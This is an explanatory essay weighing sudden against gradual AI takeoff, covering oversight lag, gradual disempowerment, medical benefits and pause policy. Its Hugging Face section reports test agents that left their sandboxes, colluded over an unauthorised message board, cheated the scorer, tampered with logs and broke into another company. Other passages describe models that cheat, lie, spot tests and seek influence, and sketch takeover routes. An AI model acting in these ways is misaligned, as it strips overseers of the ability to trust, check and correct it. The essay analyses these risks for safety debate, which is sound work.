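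Carlsmith takes Hanson's point about human descendants seriously. If our descendants' values would horrify us even after careful thought, we seem to have a reason to control them too, and he finds that uncomfortable. A reader of his essay adds that people who fear AI tend to imagine all AIs on the same side. Clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common besides being clever.

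Even if Hanson is right about where the fear comes from, AI could still be dangerous. People may have evolved to fear snakes, and some snakes are venomous. But if people would be equally frightened whether or not AI was dangerous, as his explanation implies, the strength of their fear is no evidence of danger. Likewise, calm is no evidence of safety if people would feel it either way. Academics told Field and colleagues that taking an intelligence explosion seriously could make them look like cranks, while staff at AI companies said their leaders encouraged them to discuss it, and neither pressure has anything to do with whether an explosion will happen.

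### Bias or good sense

Dread can lead people to take greater risks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths in a year. Drivers have more control than airline passengers, but usually not enough to make driving safer than flying.

Control is worth having when people can use it to prevent harm or correct mistakes. A patient who refuses an effective drug because it is new may be making the same error as those drivers. A patient who objects to a drug because doctors can't stop the treatment once it starts has a much better case, even if both are equally afraid.

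Fear of a sudden takeoff is probably part aversion to uncertainty and part reasonable concern about danger. Ellsberg's urns show that people avoid unknown odds even when nothing threatens them, so some of the fear would probably remain if AI were safe. But dread also depends partly on how much control people have and how bad the worst outcome could be, and most of the experts Field and colleagues interviewed worried that people wouldn't be able to keep up. These worries are sensible if takeoff is fast and hard to reverse.

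A survey could measure the mixture better than existing ones do by describing several equally strange takeoffs that differ in speed and in whether people could reverse them. If respondents feared them all about equally, that would support Hanson. If they feared the slow, reversible ones much less, the loss of control would be a better explanation.

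## How a sudden change could be catastrophic, and how a gradual one could be

Being unable to keep up with AI could mean anything from a few bad years to the end of humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that people often lump together. In extinction, everyone dies. In irreversible collapse, some people survive but can never rebuild. In permanent disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have permanently lost all real influence over the future. Each outcome needs its own argument, because a war or a financial crash can be terrible without leading to any of them.

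A change is catastrophic only if people lose the ability to recover from it, and some of the harm from speed would be recoverable. For example, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the costs of moving workers between jobs may rise with the speed of the change, as some economists think happened when Chinese imports displaced American manufacturing. If an occupation disappears over thirty years, most of its workers can retire from it, but if it disappears over three years, most of them lose their jobs.

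### Fewer chances to correct mistakes

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argue that this method stops working once AI is able to overpower people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can't choose exactly what goals a system ends up with.
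2. An AI whose goals differ from ours could usually achieve more of them if people were unable to interfere.
3. An AI much more capable than people would find a way to stop them interfering.
4. Nobody would be left in a position to try again.

They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the probe for years on Earth, but space differs from any test chamber, and they can't bring the probe back for repairs after launch. Likewise, the first AI able to defeat humanity would be in a situation that no AI had been in during testing.

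A short takeoff makes this worse by leaving less time to practise. Suppose a new kind of AI has a 64% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and each six-month round of use and repair halves that chance. Six rounds over three years would reduce it to 1%, while a six-month takeoff would allow only one round and leave it at 32%.

But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff, and it gives a reason to expect a gradual one to help less. Suppose half of that 64% comes from flaws that appear only once the AI is able to win. Practice can't reduce that half, so the danger is about 33% after three years of practice and 48% after six months. The more fully someone accepts their argument, the less difference they should expect the length of the takeoff to make. If all the flaws were of this kind, three years of practice would be no better than six months.

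Those who expect continuous progress can reply that AI won't go from harmless to unbeatable in one step. Weaker systems would probably attempt smaller takeovers first, and fail. People could learn from those failures if they had enough time before much stronger systems arrived.

### Oversight that learns too late

People also have to find out what an AI can do before they can decide what to allow. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an intelligence explosion may speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond.

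*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how large the mismatch could be. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They suppose that AI does all AI research, that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and that each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

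METR needed about twelve weeks to examine Anthropic's models in 2026 and publish the results. At the speed Chan and colleagues describe, AI would make more than two years of progress, at today's pace, during one such assessment. Their calculation assumes that returns to research stay at about 1.4 and nothing else slows research, so it is closer to an upper range than a forecast. Even a threefold acceleration would fit about eight months of such progress into twelve weeks.

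Automating research could also make people worse at oversight. Chan and colleagues expect researchers to lose the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems as they do less of the work themselves. A misaligned system that helped train its successor might pass on its goals, and fewer people would be able to notice.

Faster testing wouldn't solve this if AI behaves differently during tests. In a November 2026 lecture, Paul Christiano said that "AI systems, when tested, can become aware that they are being tested," and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

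AI could also help with oversight. A thousand AI inspectors could read more records in an hour than a human team could in a year. Chan and colleagues accept that AI may speed up safety research, but they consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. Adding more inspectors doesn't help much if people need to trust them before they can check them.

### Attacks that arrive before defences

AI could speed up attackers more than defenders. Chan and colleagues use the example of viruses and vaccines. AI might help to design both, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

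Suppose terrorists need four years to design a new virus. A vaccine takes one year to design and two years to manufacture and distribute, so if both projects start together, the vaccine is ready a year before the virus. Now suppose AI makes design ten times as fast and changes nothing else:

| | Virus ready | Vaccine ready | Who is first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 48 months | 36 months | The vaccine, by 12 months |
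| With AI | about 5 months | about 25 months | The virus, by about 20 months |

The vaccine arrives almost a year sooner than it would have without AI, but people are in much more danger. The same mismatch could appear elsewhere if AI first speeds up work that computers can check, such as software and computational chemistry, and does less for messier work, as Cunningham and colleagues expect. Much of defenders' work is messy, including persuading people to take precautions, inspecting buildings and replacing old equipment.

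Defenders have a better chance in cybersecurity, where both sides use software. An AI that can find a weakness in a program can often help repair it, and Chan and colleagues think the two sides could keep pace. But a hospital may take months to install a repair that an AI wrote in a minute. In fields where defence already has the advantage, better technology on both sides could make attacks less attractive.

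This danger doesn't require misaligned AI, since a person could direct the attack. It also depends more on the order in which abilities arrive than on the overall speed of progress. A government that stockpiled protective equipment and built vaccine factories in advance would shorten the slow part of the defence and so have less to fear from faster design.

### A lead that nobody can check

Companies and governments restrain each other partly because none is overwhelmingly more capable than the rest. A sudden takeoff could make one of them far more capable even if its lead, measured in months, stayed the same. Suppose one company is always three months ahead of its closest rival. If the efficiency of AI software doubles once a year, the leader's software is 1.19 times as efficient as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's is eight times as efficient.

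An eightfold advantage in software doesn't make one side eight times as powerful, because the rival might have more chips, money or soldiers. But Cunningham and colleagues think even a small technical lead could turn into a large difference in what each side can do. Chan and colleagues give the example of a state that turns a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, perhaps in cyberspace. A rival that saw this coming might attack first, so the expectation of an intelligence explosion could lead to war even if the explosion never happened.

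The danger exists inside countries as well. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI did their jobs, the dictator would need far fewer people's cooperation. Cunningham and colleagues add that rapid change might temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to take control of institutions before the rules were updated.

A leading company can also lose its lead when rivals copy its published methods, hire its staff or steal its secrets. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Christiano argues that the leading laboratories can't protect their models well enough to stop theft. Weak security makes a lasting monopoly less likely, but it also makes it harder to be careful, because a company that built a dangerous model and decided to wait might lose the model to somebody who wouldn't wait.

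### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents a hacking test that included some impossible problems. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems, but the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with the logs. The attack on Hugging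 Face was part of this effort.

Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one that wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning. The agent delayed, then appeared to agree to an experiment that would make it fail its own task.

The investigation shows how oversight can fall behind. The three investigators had far more material than they could read in the time they had, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They noticed no cases in which it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have caught one. They also found it unreliable at this kind of work.

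Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, according to the summary published with his lectures. The agents took control of the computers running their own test. He thinks the main differences were that they didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

Those are large omissions. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, so the hacking is less surprising than the cooperation or the attempt to alter records. The agents also seem to have aimed only for a good score. But an agent that aims for a good score has some reason to deceive anyone who might lower it, so the step from cheating a scorer to treating people as obstacles may be smaller than it sounds. Seeking control of a country is a much larger step, and the incident offers little evidence about whether AI would take it.

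Both sides of the dispute about speed can cite this case. AI misbehaved seriously before it was able to do irreparable damage, people found out, and OpenAI slowed some of its research and strengthened its monitoring. This is how correction should work in a gradual takeoff. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. She expected extremely rapid progress over the following six months. If she is right, companies may build systems that could do irreparable damage without another warning before they have finished responding to this one.

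### Christiano's forecast

Christiano argued for years that AI progress would be fairly continuous, so his recent forecasts have attracted a lot of attention. In the interview with Patel, he gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence will arrive within a year if companies don't slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if companies went at full speed. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms for now.

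Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. In his lectures, he called the risk of this within three years "high". He thought the odds would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

As Christiano says, these numbers come from judgement. He has no quantitative model to derive them from and no set of similar events to compare them with. We can still check roughly what they imply. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the chance of superintelligence within a year is one in three, and the full-speed risk of takeover in that year is above 10%, then superintelligence would lead to a takeover within the same year more than 30% of the time. The 10% figure itself allows for some slowing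 down, so dividing it by one third would mix a future with slowing and one without.

Christiano's forecast is compatible with his view that progress will be continuous, since continuous progress can still be extremely fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that Christiano describes nearly the same world he might have described in 2016, apart from the dates.

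The earlier dates are partly due to recent progress in mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano believes AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had. He asks what would happen if AI sped up machine learning research in the same way. He acknowledges that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but AI companies are also trying much harder to automate it. The comparison is only suggestive, because a mathematician can check a proof without training a new model, while testing an idea in machine learning often requires training one.

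He also says an AI might win by using hacking, political persuasion, drones and robots, or new weapons, and that it wouldn't have to fight all of humanity at once. Gibbs quotes his suggestion that it could "recruit human allies" and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power.

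Other researchers disagree about how bad things could get and how soon. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10%. It also cites the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thinks AI could worsen serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons but sees no credible way for it to cause human extinction in the near future. Marcus could be right about extinction without refuting Christiano, whose definition of a takeover doesn't require everyone to die, though Christiano thinks many people probably would.

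### How people could lose control gradually

Christiano also wrote *What failure looks like* (2019), one of the best-known accounts of a catastrophe without a sudden takeoff. He argued that the familiar picture, in which a powerful AI surprises its makers and quickly defeats everyone, was probably wrong, and described two problems that could grow slowly instead.

A gradual change could be catastrophic partly because machine learning is best at improving things we can measure. Suppose a city tells an AI to reduce crime and judges it by the number of crimes people report. The AI could prevent burglaries, or it could make reporting a burglary so tedious that victims give up. At first, officials would notice the difference and correct it. As AI took over more of the economy and government, the measures would keep improving while fewer people understood why. Companies would report profits and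 voters would feel well informed, but neither would be a reliable sign that things were going well.

Training might also produce systems that seek influence, because seeking influence is often a good way to score well. Such systems would behave usefully as long as that was the best way to keep their positions. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might cause several to fail at once, and people might find they could no longer run things without them. The catastrophe would look sudden, even though people had come to depend on the systems over many years.

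*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, goes further by removing the need for any AI to seek power. Its argument is about why institutions serve people at all:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create things.
2. As AI becomes better and cheaper at these activities, institutions will need people less.
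3. Competition will punish those that keep relying on people anyway.
4. Institutions will therefore drift away from human interests, and people will have less and less power to pull them back.

A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If nearly all its revenue came from AI companies, it would have a reason to look after the companies. Some governments funded by oil already depend very little on their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the different kinds of decline to reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to change the law, and the new law could make human workers even less necessary.

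A fairly good objection to this is that if each AI does what its owner wants, owners and voters could use AI to protect their influence, and would have years to do so. A country could tax AI companies and share the money while voters could still demand it. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that each step would seem reasonable to whoever took it. A firm that kept a human manager out of principle might lose customers to a firm that didn't, and AI companies might leave a country that taxed them heavily. So the argument depends on how well people can coordinate, as well as on what AI can do.

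A gradual takeoff gives people more time to coordinate, but it can also be harder to resist because there is no obvious moment to object. People might react strongly if AI took every government job on the same day, and hardly at all if it took 5% of them each year.

### When capability outpaces safeguards

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. The gap can grow at any speed. Suppose AI capability is at 50 on some scale, and our safeguards can cope with anything up to 60:

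| | AI gains per year | Safeguards gain per year | When AI overtakes them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual, with weak effort on safety | 5 | 3 | After 5 years |
| Gradual, with strong effort | 5 | 5 | Never |
| Sudden, with safeguards at human speed | 40 | 10 | After 4 months |
| Sudden, with AI improving the safeguards | 40 | 40 | Never |

Nobody has such a scale, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the gap is only a way of organising questions and can widen without danger if the safeguards started with a large enough margin. But the table shows why speed matters, even though it doesn't decide the outcome alone. Safeguards include laws, trained inspectors and secure buildings, which people can produce only so fast. The last row is possible only if AI does most of the safety work and we have good reason to trust it.

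### Whether physical experiments would slow AI down

An AI developing new weapons or machines would have to test them in the physical world, where thinking faster doesn't make cells grow faster. Hendrik Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, models this constraint in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026).

In his model, a researcher repeatedly chooses an idea to test. Intelligence is the probability, β, of picking a good idea deliberately. Otherwise the researcher picks at random, and a fraction r of the available ideas are good (this r has nothing to do with the returns to research). The chance that the next test succeeds is therefore

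β + (1 − β)r.

Suppose 1% of ideas are good. An ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 succeeds 10.9% of the time, and a superintelligent one with β = 0.9 succeeds 90.1% of the time, which makes it about 8.3 times as fast. If half of the ideas are good, the rates are 55% and 95%, and the superintelligent researcher is only 1.7 times as fast. However rare good ideas are, it can't be more than 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 times as fast.

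This is a useful correction to stories in which a superintelligence invents everything almost immediately. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser of ideas took about 95 times as long in a physical field as in a digital one, mainly because each test took 100 times as long. But the limit of nine depends on the value of β he chose for ordinary researchers, and with β = 0.009 it would be 100. The model also gives every test a fixed length, whereas a cleverer scientist can often design a quicker or more informative experiment, and a company could run thousands of experiments at once.

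More importantly, a takeover might not need new physical technology. Luuk accepts that the limit is much weaker for purely digital routes, and that a disaster could come from dangerous systems that already exist. He therefore recommends restricting what AI is allowed to do and know. In his digital simulations, adding steps that needed authorisation cut the superintelligence's advantage over an ordinary researcher from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. This works only if the AI can't get round the authorisation, and OpenAI's agents did obtain internet access they weren't supposed to have.

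Physical limits are a better objection to a takeover within days than to one within years. They offer almost no protection against gradual disempowerment, in which people themselves build the factories and hand over the jobs.

### Whether rival AIs would check one another

There will probably be many advanced AI systems with different owners, and a system that tried to seize power would threaten the others as well as us. People could pay some AIs to watch the rest. We restrain powerful people in the same way, without needing anyone to be perfectly trustworthy.

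The protection depends on how independent the AIs are. Suppose ten systems each have a 50% chance of reporting a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is about 0.1%. If all ten are copies of one model and make the same decision, the chance is 50%. The Hugging Face incident is discouraging because about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to cooperate. But they all came from one company and were working on the same kind of test. Systems with different makers and conflicting tasks might have less reason to help each other.

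Rivalry between AIs also doesn't guarantee that people benefit. European empires often checked one another's ambitions, but they sometimes agreed on how to divide other people's land. Powerful AIs that couldn't defeat each other might reach a similar agreement, particularly if people had little to offer them. A sudden takeoff could also leave one system so far ahead that its rivals couldn't check it. Competition is therefore more reassuring if takeoff is gradual, although Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out.

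### Whether good behaviour today is reassuring

Millions of people use AI every day, and it usually does roughly what they ask. If training produced systems with dangerous goals, we might expect to see more signs of them by now. This is real evidence against the view that AI will inevitably turn on its makers at the first opportunity.

But ordinary use is mostly evidence about ordinary situations. A cashier who has never stolen from the till is probably honest with small sums, but we know less about what she would do if she could take a billion dollars without being punished. No AI has yet had a realistic chance to overpower a government, so we haven't seen what one would do with that chance. Rare failures also become common at a large enough scale. If AI agents carried out a billion tasks a day and one in a million went seriously wrong, there would be a thousand serious failures a day.

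Good behaviour is also less informative if training teaches AI to hide bad behaviour. Christiano argues that today's methods produce models that try to get high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes stop and sometimes learn to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. An outsider who sees fewer cases of cheating can't easily tell which has happened. Developers could find out more by giving models convincing opportunities to cheat and secretly recording what they do, but this becomes harder as models get better at recognising tests.

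## How a sudden change could be good, and what slowing it would buy or cost

About 60 million people die every year. Most die of heart disease, cancer and other illnesses that become common with age, and nearly five million are children under five. If superintelligence could prevent half of these deaths, each year without it would mean about 30 million preventable deaths. That is a powerful reason to want a sudden takeoff, if sudden means fast.

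### A century of medicine in ten years

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI would give biology and medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. By powerful AI he means something like a country of geniuses working inside a data centre. The results he imagines include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers, according to McCarty in *Levers for Biological Progress*.

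Amodei asks how much the extra intelligence from such AI is worth when other things are scarce. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. In biology, data are scarce, cells and animals grow at their own speed, and living things are so complicated that it is hard to tell what causes what. Clinical trials add more delays. Amodei rejects the view that such AI would transform the world almost at once, but also the view that it would add very little because progress depends on real-world data and slow institutions.

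He still expects discoveries to come at least ten times as fast. Much of the progress in biology comes from a few breakthroughs, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and the same few researchers often make several of them. He takes this as a sign that breakthroughs depend on skill more than luck. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool. AI that did everything a biologist does, including planning experiments and telling people how to run them, might have spotted its potential sooner.

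This is plausible but not conclusive, because a scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money, better students and better equipment, which all help her make a second. Even Amodei, one of the best-known optimists, was very sceptical of a hundred years of medical progress in one year, though he was open to a thousand years of it in 5 to 10.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar case in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He hoped for fast progress in small steps rather than a discontinuity. He wrote that takeoff had already started, and that progress would be very different once researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month. But he expected daily life to change gently, because people soon take new wonders for granted. He accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, and hoped the world would get rich quickly enough to afford policies it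 couldn't consider before.

### How soon patients would benefit

If a drug takes three years to discover and seven years to test on people, AI that made discovery ten times as fast would only cut the wait from 10 years to 7.3. But AI could also choose better drugs to test. Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches patients. If AI raised this to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments. Patients would still wait about seven years, and then new treatments would arrive very quickly.

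Amodei thinks trials could become shorter too. Most drugs help only a little, so researchers need many patients to tell the effect from chance. The number they need falls with the square of the effect, so a drug three times as effective needs about a ninth as many patients. The best COVID-19 vaccines worked extremely well and reached the public in less than a year.

Better drugs don't shorten every trial, though. To be 95% sure of seeing a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, researchers have to give the drug to about 30,000 people. They also can't show in six months that a treatment adds ten years to people's lives, unless some early sign reliably predicts it.

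A reader commenting at Asimov Press, which published McCarty's essay, argues that today's slow trials matter less if all of science speeds up. The mathematician John von Neumann never discovered a drug, but he helped develop the computer, which has contributed to many drugs. AI might likewise speed up medicine mainly through new tools, such as a simulation good enough to replace some trials. Researchers would first have to compare the simulation with real patients.

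The benefits might also reach people very unequally. Combination therapy made HIV a manageable disease in rich countries from 1996, but most Africans who needed it couldn't get it until well over a decade later. Amodei hoped that AI could help developing countries grow by 20% a year, which would make their economies about six times as large in a decade. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He was less confident about this than about curing disease, which seems right, because a vaccine works in any country but growth also depends on whether governments and companies take good advice.

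Fast progress is also hard to adjust to, for institutions as much as for displaced workers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If a treatment let most people live to 120, for example, governments would have to redesign pensions quickly. Such problems aren't a reason to withhold the treatment, but they reduce the benefit of getting everything at once.

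### Benefits that need speed

Suppose AI eventually cures 100 diseases, each of which kills 10,000 people a year. The number of lives it saves in the first ten years depends on when the cures arrive:

| When the cures arrive | Deaths prevented within ten years |
| --- | --- |
| All 100 at the end of the first year | 9 million |
| Ten at the end of each year | 4.5 million |
| All 100 at the end of the tenth year | None |

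A sudden takeoff saves more lives than a gradual one if both start now, because patients get cures earlier. But if both finish at the same time, the gradual one saves more, because some of its cures arrive along the way. A sudden takeoff that starts late may therefore help patients less than a gradual one already under way.

Speed matters most for benefits with a deadline. A dying patient needs a treatment this year, and a vaccine is much more useful before a pandemic than after it. Most other benefits, such as cheap energy, shorter working hours and a better understanding of the universe, would be just as good if they arrived ten years later, although fewer people alive today would enjoy them.

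### What a year of delay costs

Nick Bostrom has given two very different answers to this question. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* considers all the people who could ever live if humanity settled other galaxies. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a decade's delay would lose an enormous number of possible lives but only a tiny share of the total, while extinction would lose them all. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

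In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without superintelligence we will all die of something anyway. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's answer to Yudkowsky and Soares: "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

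This way of counting can justify very high risks. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would either extend this to 1,400 years or kill everyone immediately. Even with a 97% chance of death, the 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than 40. Bostrom doesn't recommend this gamble. His more complicated models account for, among other things, extra years being worth less to someone who already has many. Even in these models, accepting a high risk is often the better choice.

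But we could also launch superintelligence later. Suppose launching it today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, so the average person has an 80% chance of living to enjoy it. About 0.7% of people die each year, so waiting a year improves her chance only if safety research in that year reduces the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, to below 19.4%. For an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying in the next year, the risk would have to fall below 15.8%.

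Even someone who cares only about living people can have good reason to wait, if waiting makes AI safer. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes Bostrom's advice for many cases, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This makes sense if researchers learn most about safety once they have the system to study. But it requires companies to stop when the system is most valuable and rivals most want to steal it.

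The 58-year-old mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom says in the version he posted online that he left out important considerations, including how timing affects the risk to humanity's whole future. His two papers therefore don't contradict each other. People who care mainly about future generations should accept a very long delay for a small gain in safety, and those who care mainly about people alive today should accept a much shorter one.

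### Risk per step and risk per month

Waiting doesn't automatically make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), separates two sources of danger. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long this takes. "State hazard" comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up every month. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless safety researchers use the time to reduce the danger.

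Imagine a takeoff with four steps. At full speed it takes 18 months, and each step has a 5% risk of catastrophe. At half speed it takes 36 months, and the extra research reduces the risk of each step to 3%. The table simply adds the risks, which slightly overstates the total:

| Speed | Monthly risk | Risk from the four steps | Risk from the months | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 0.2% | 20% | 3.6% | 23.6% |
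| Half | 0.2% | 12% | 7.2% | 19.2% |
| Full | 0.6% | 20% | 10.8% | 30.8% |
| Half | 0.6% | 12% | 21.6% | 33.6% |

Slowing down is safer if the monthly risk is 0.2% and more dangerous if it is 0.6%. The two speeds are equally safe at about 0.44%. If the extra time produced no useful research, the half-speed takeoff would be worse even at 0.2%, with a total risk of 27.2%.

The example leaves out that safety research also reduces the monthly risk in Gan's model, which favours slowing down. If it cut that risk from 0.6% to 0.36%, the same proportion as for the steps, the half-speed total would be about 25% instead of 33.6%.

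People of different ages could agree on the facts and still prefer different takeoff speeds. An average person, with a 0.2% monthly risk of dying of something else, has about a 76% chance of living through the fast takeoff. With the slow one, the chance is about 80%, after allowing for that risk over the extra 18 months. The 80-year-old's chance with the slow takeoff is only about 75%, so he would be slightly better off with the fast one.

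Gan's full model has capability F, which rises from 0 to 1 during takeoff, and a stock of safety knowledge S. The hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where h is the danger of using models at that level, k is the danger per unit of progress, and speed is how fast F is rising. Knowledge reduces both dangers and keeps protecting later models, so research done early is useful for longer. On the other hand, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), another paper using the model, points out that early researchers have less computing power and weaker models to work with.

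In Gan's main scenario, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. A year of safety research at the usual level reduces the hazard of any later AI model by 64%, and two years reduce it by 87%. But Gan took his main targets from judgements by the AI Futures Project and chose the productivity of safety research to match them. His results show what follows from those judgements, but they aren't evidence that the judgements are correct. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

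The missing number matters for policy. The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting each company to about a 1% risk of catastrophe a month. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. This would take about 17 months if a laboratory used all its computing power for it. If the laboratory can delay by one year, it has 30 months for the whole takeoff. It can't stay within both the risk limit and the 30 months unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

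Gan also describes a policy of doing safety research first and then developing capability at the original pace. If safety research is just productive enough for this to work, the policy reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose about 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. If safety research is any less productive, the policy breaks one of the two limits.

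### Whether to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately, since no company or country wants to slow down alone. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve AI more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

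In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time couldn't plan, deceive or act well enough to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He thinks today's models can teach them a great deal, and that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over computers across the whole internet. His case for slowing down depends on safety research having become more productive, and Gan's model supports his case if it has.

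In his interview with Patel, Paul Christiano argued for a stricter policy, under which companies would pause algorithmic progress until they could protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he thinks, China could steal a superintelligence, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. A pause tied to security also has a fairly clear end, unlike one that lasts until AI is safe.

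Noah Smith objects on his blog, Noahpinion, that slowing AI progress can't prevent an intelligence explosion. Halving the pace would delay one due in 2028 to about 2030, and one due in 2032 to about 2037. Once it began, alignment researchers would immediately fall behind, and the superintelligent AI would determine its own alignment. He thinks only a complete halt could prevent this, and he doesn't believe anyone could achieve one.

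Smith is right that slowing down doesn't remove the threshold. But postponing an explosion by two to five years could still help a lot if researchers learn enough in that time to make the first superintelligence safe. He also overlooks rules that keep working once an explosion starts. A fixed waiting period, if everyone obeys it, slows progress most when progress is fastest. For example, if companies had to wait 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, a generation that normally takes six months would take 50% longer, and one that AI had shortened to a month would take four times as long.

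### Idle computing power

A pause could also make the later takeoff more sudden. Companies might keep building data centres while they wait, and then restart with many more chips. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples every year, which doubles the speed of research. The table assumes that a laboratory pauses at the start of takeoff and then goes back to full speed. The times come from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*:

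| Length of pause | Length of takeoff after it | Total time until takeoff ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 23.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 30.5 months |

A one-year pause delays the end of takeoff by only about five months and makes takeoff considerably faster. If people need time during takeoff to notice and correct mistakes, the faster takeoff cancels some of the pause's benefit.

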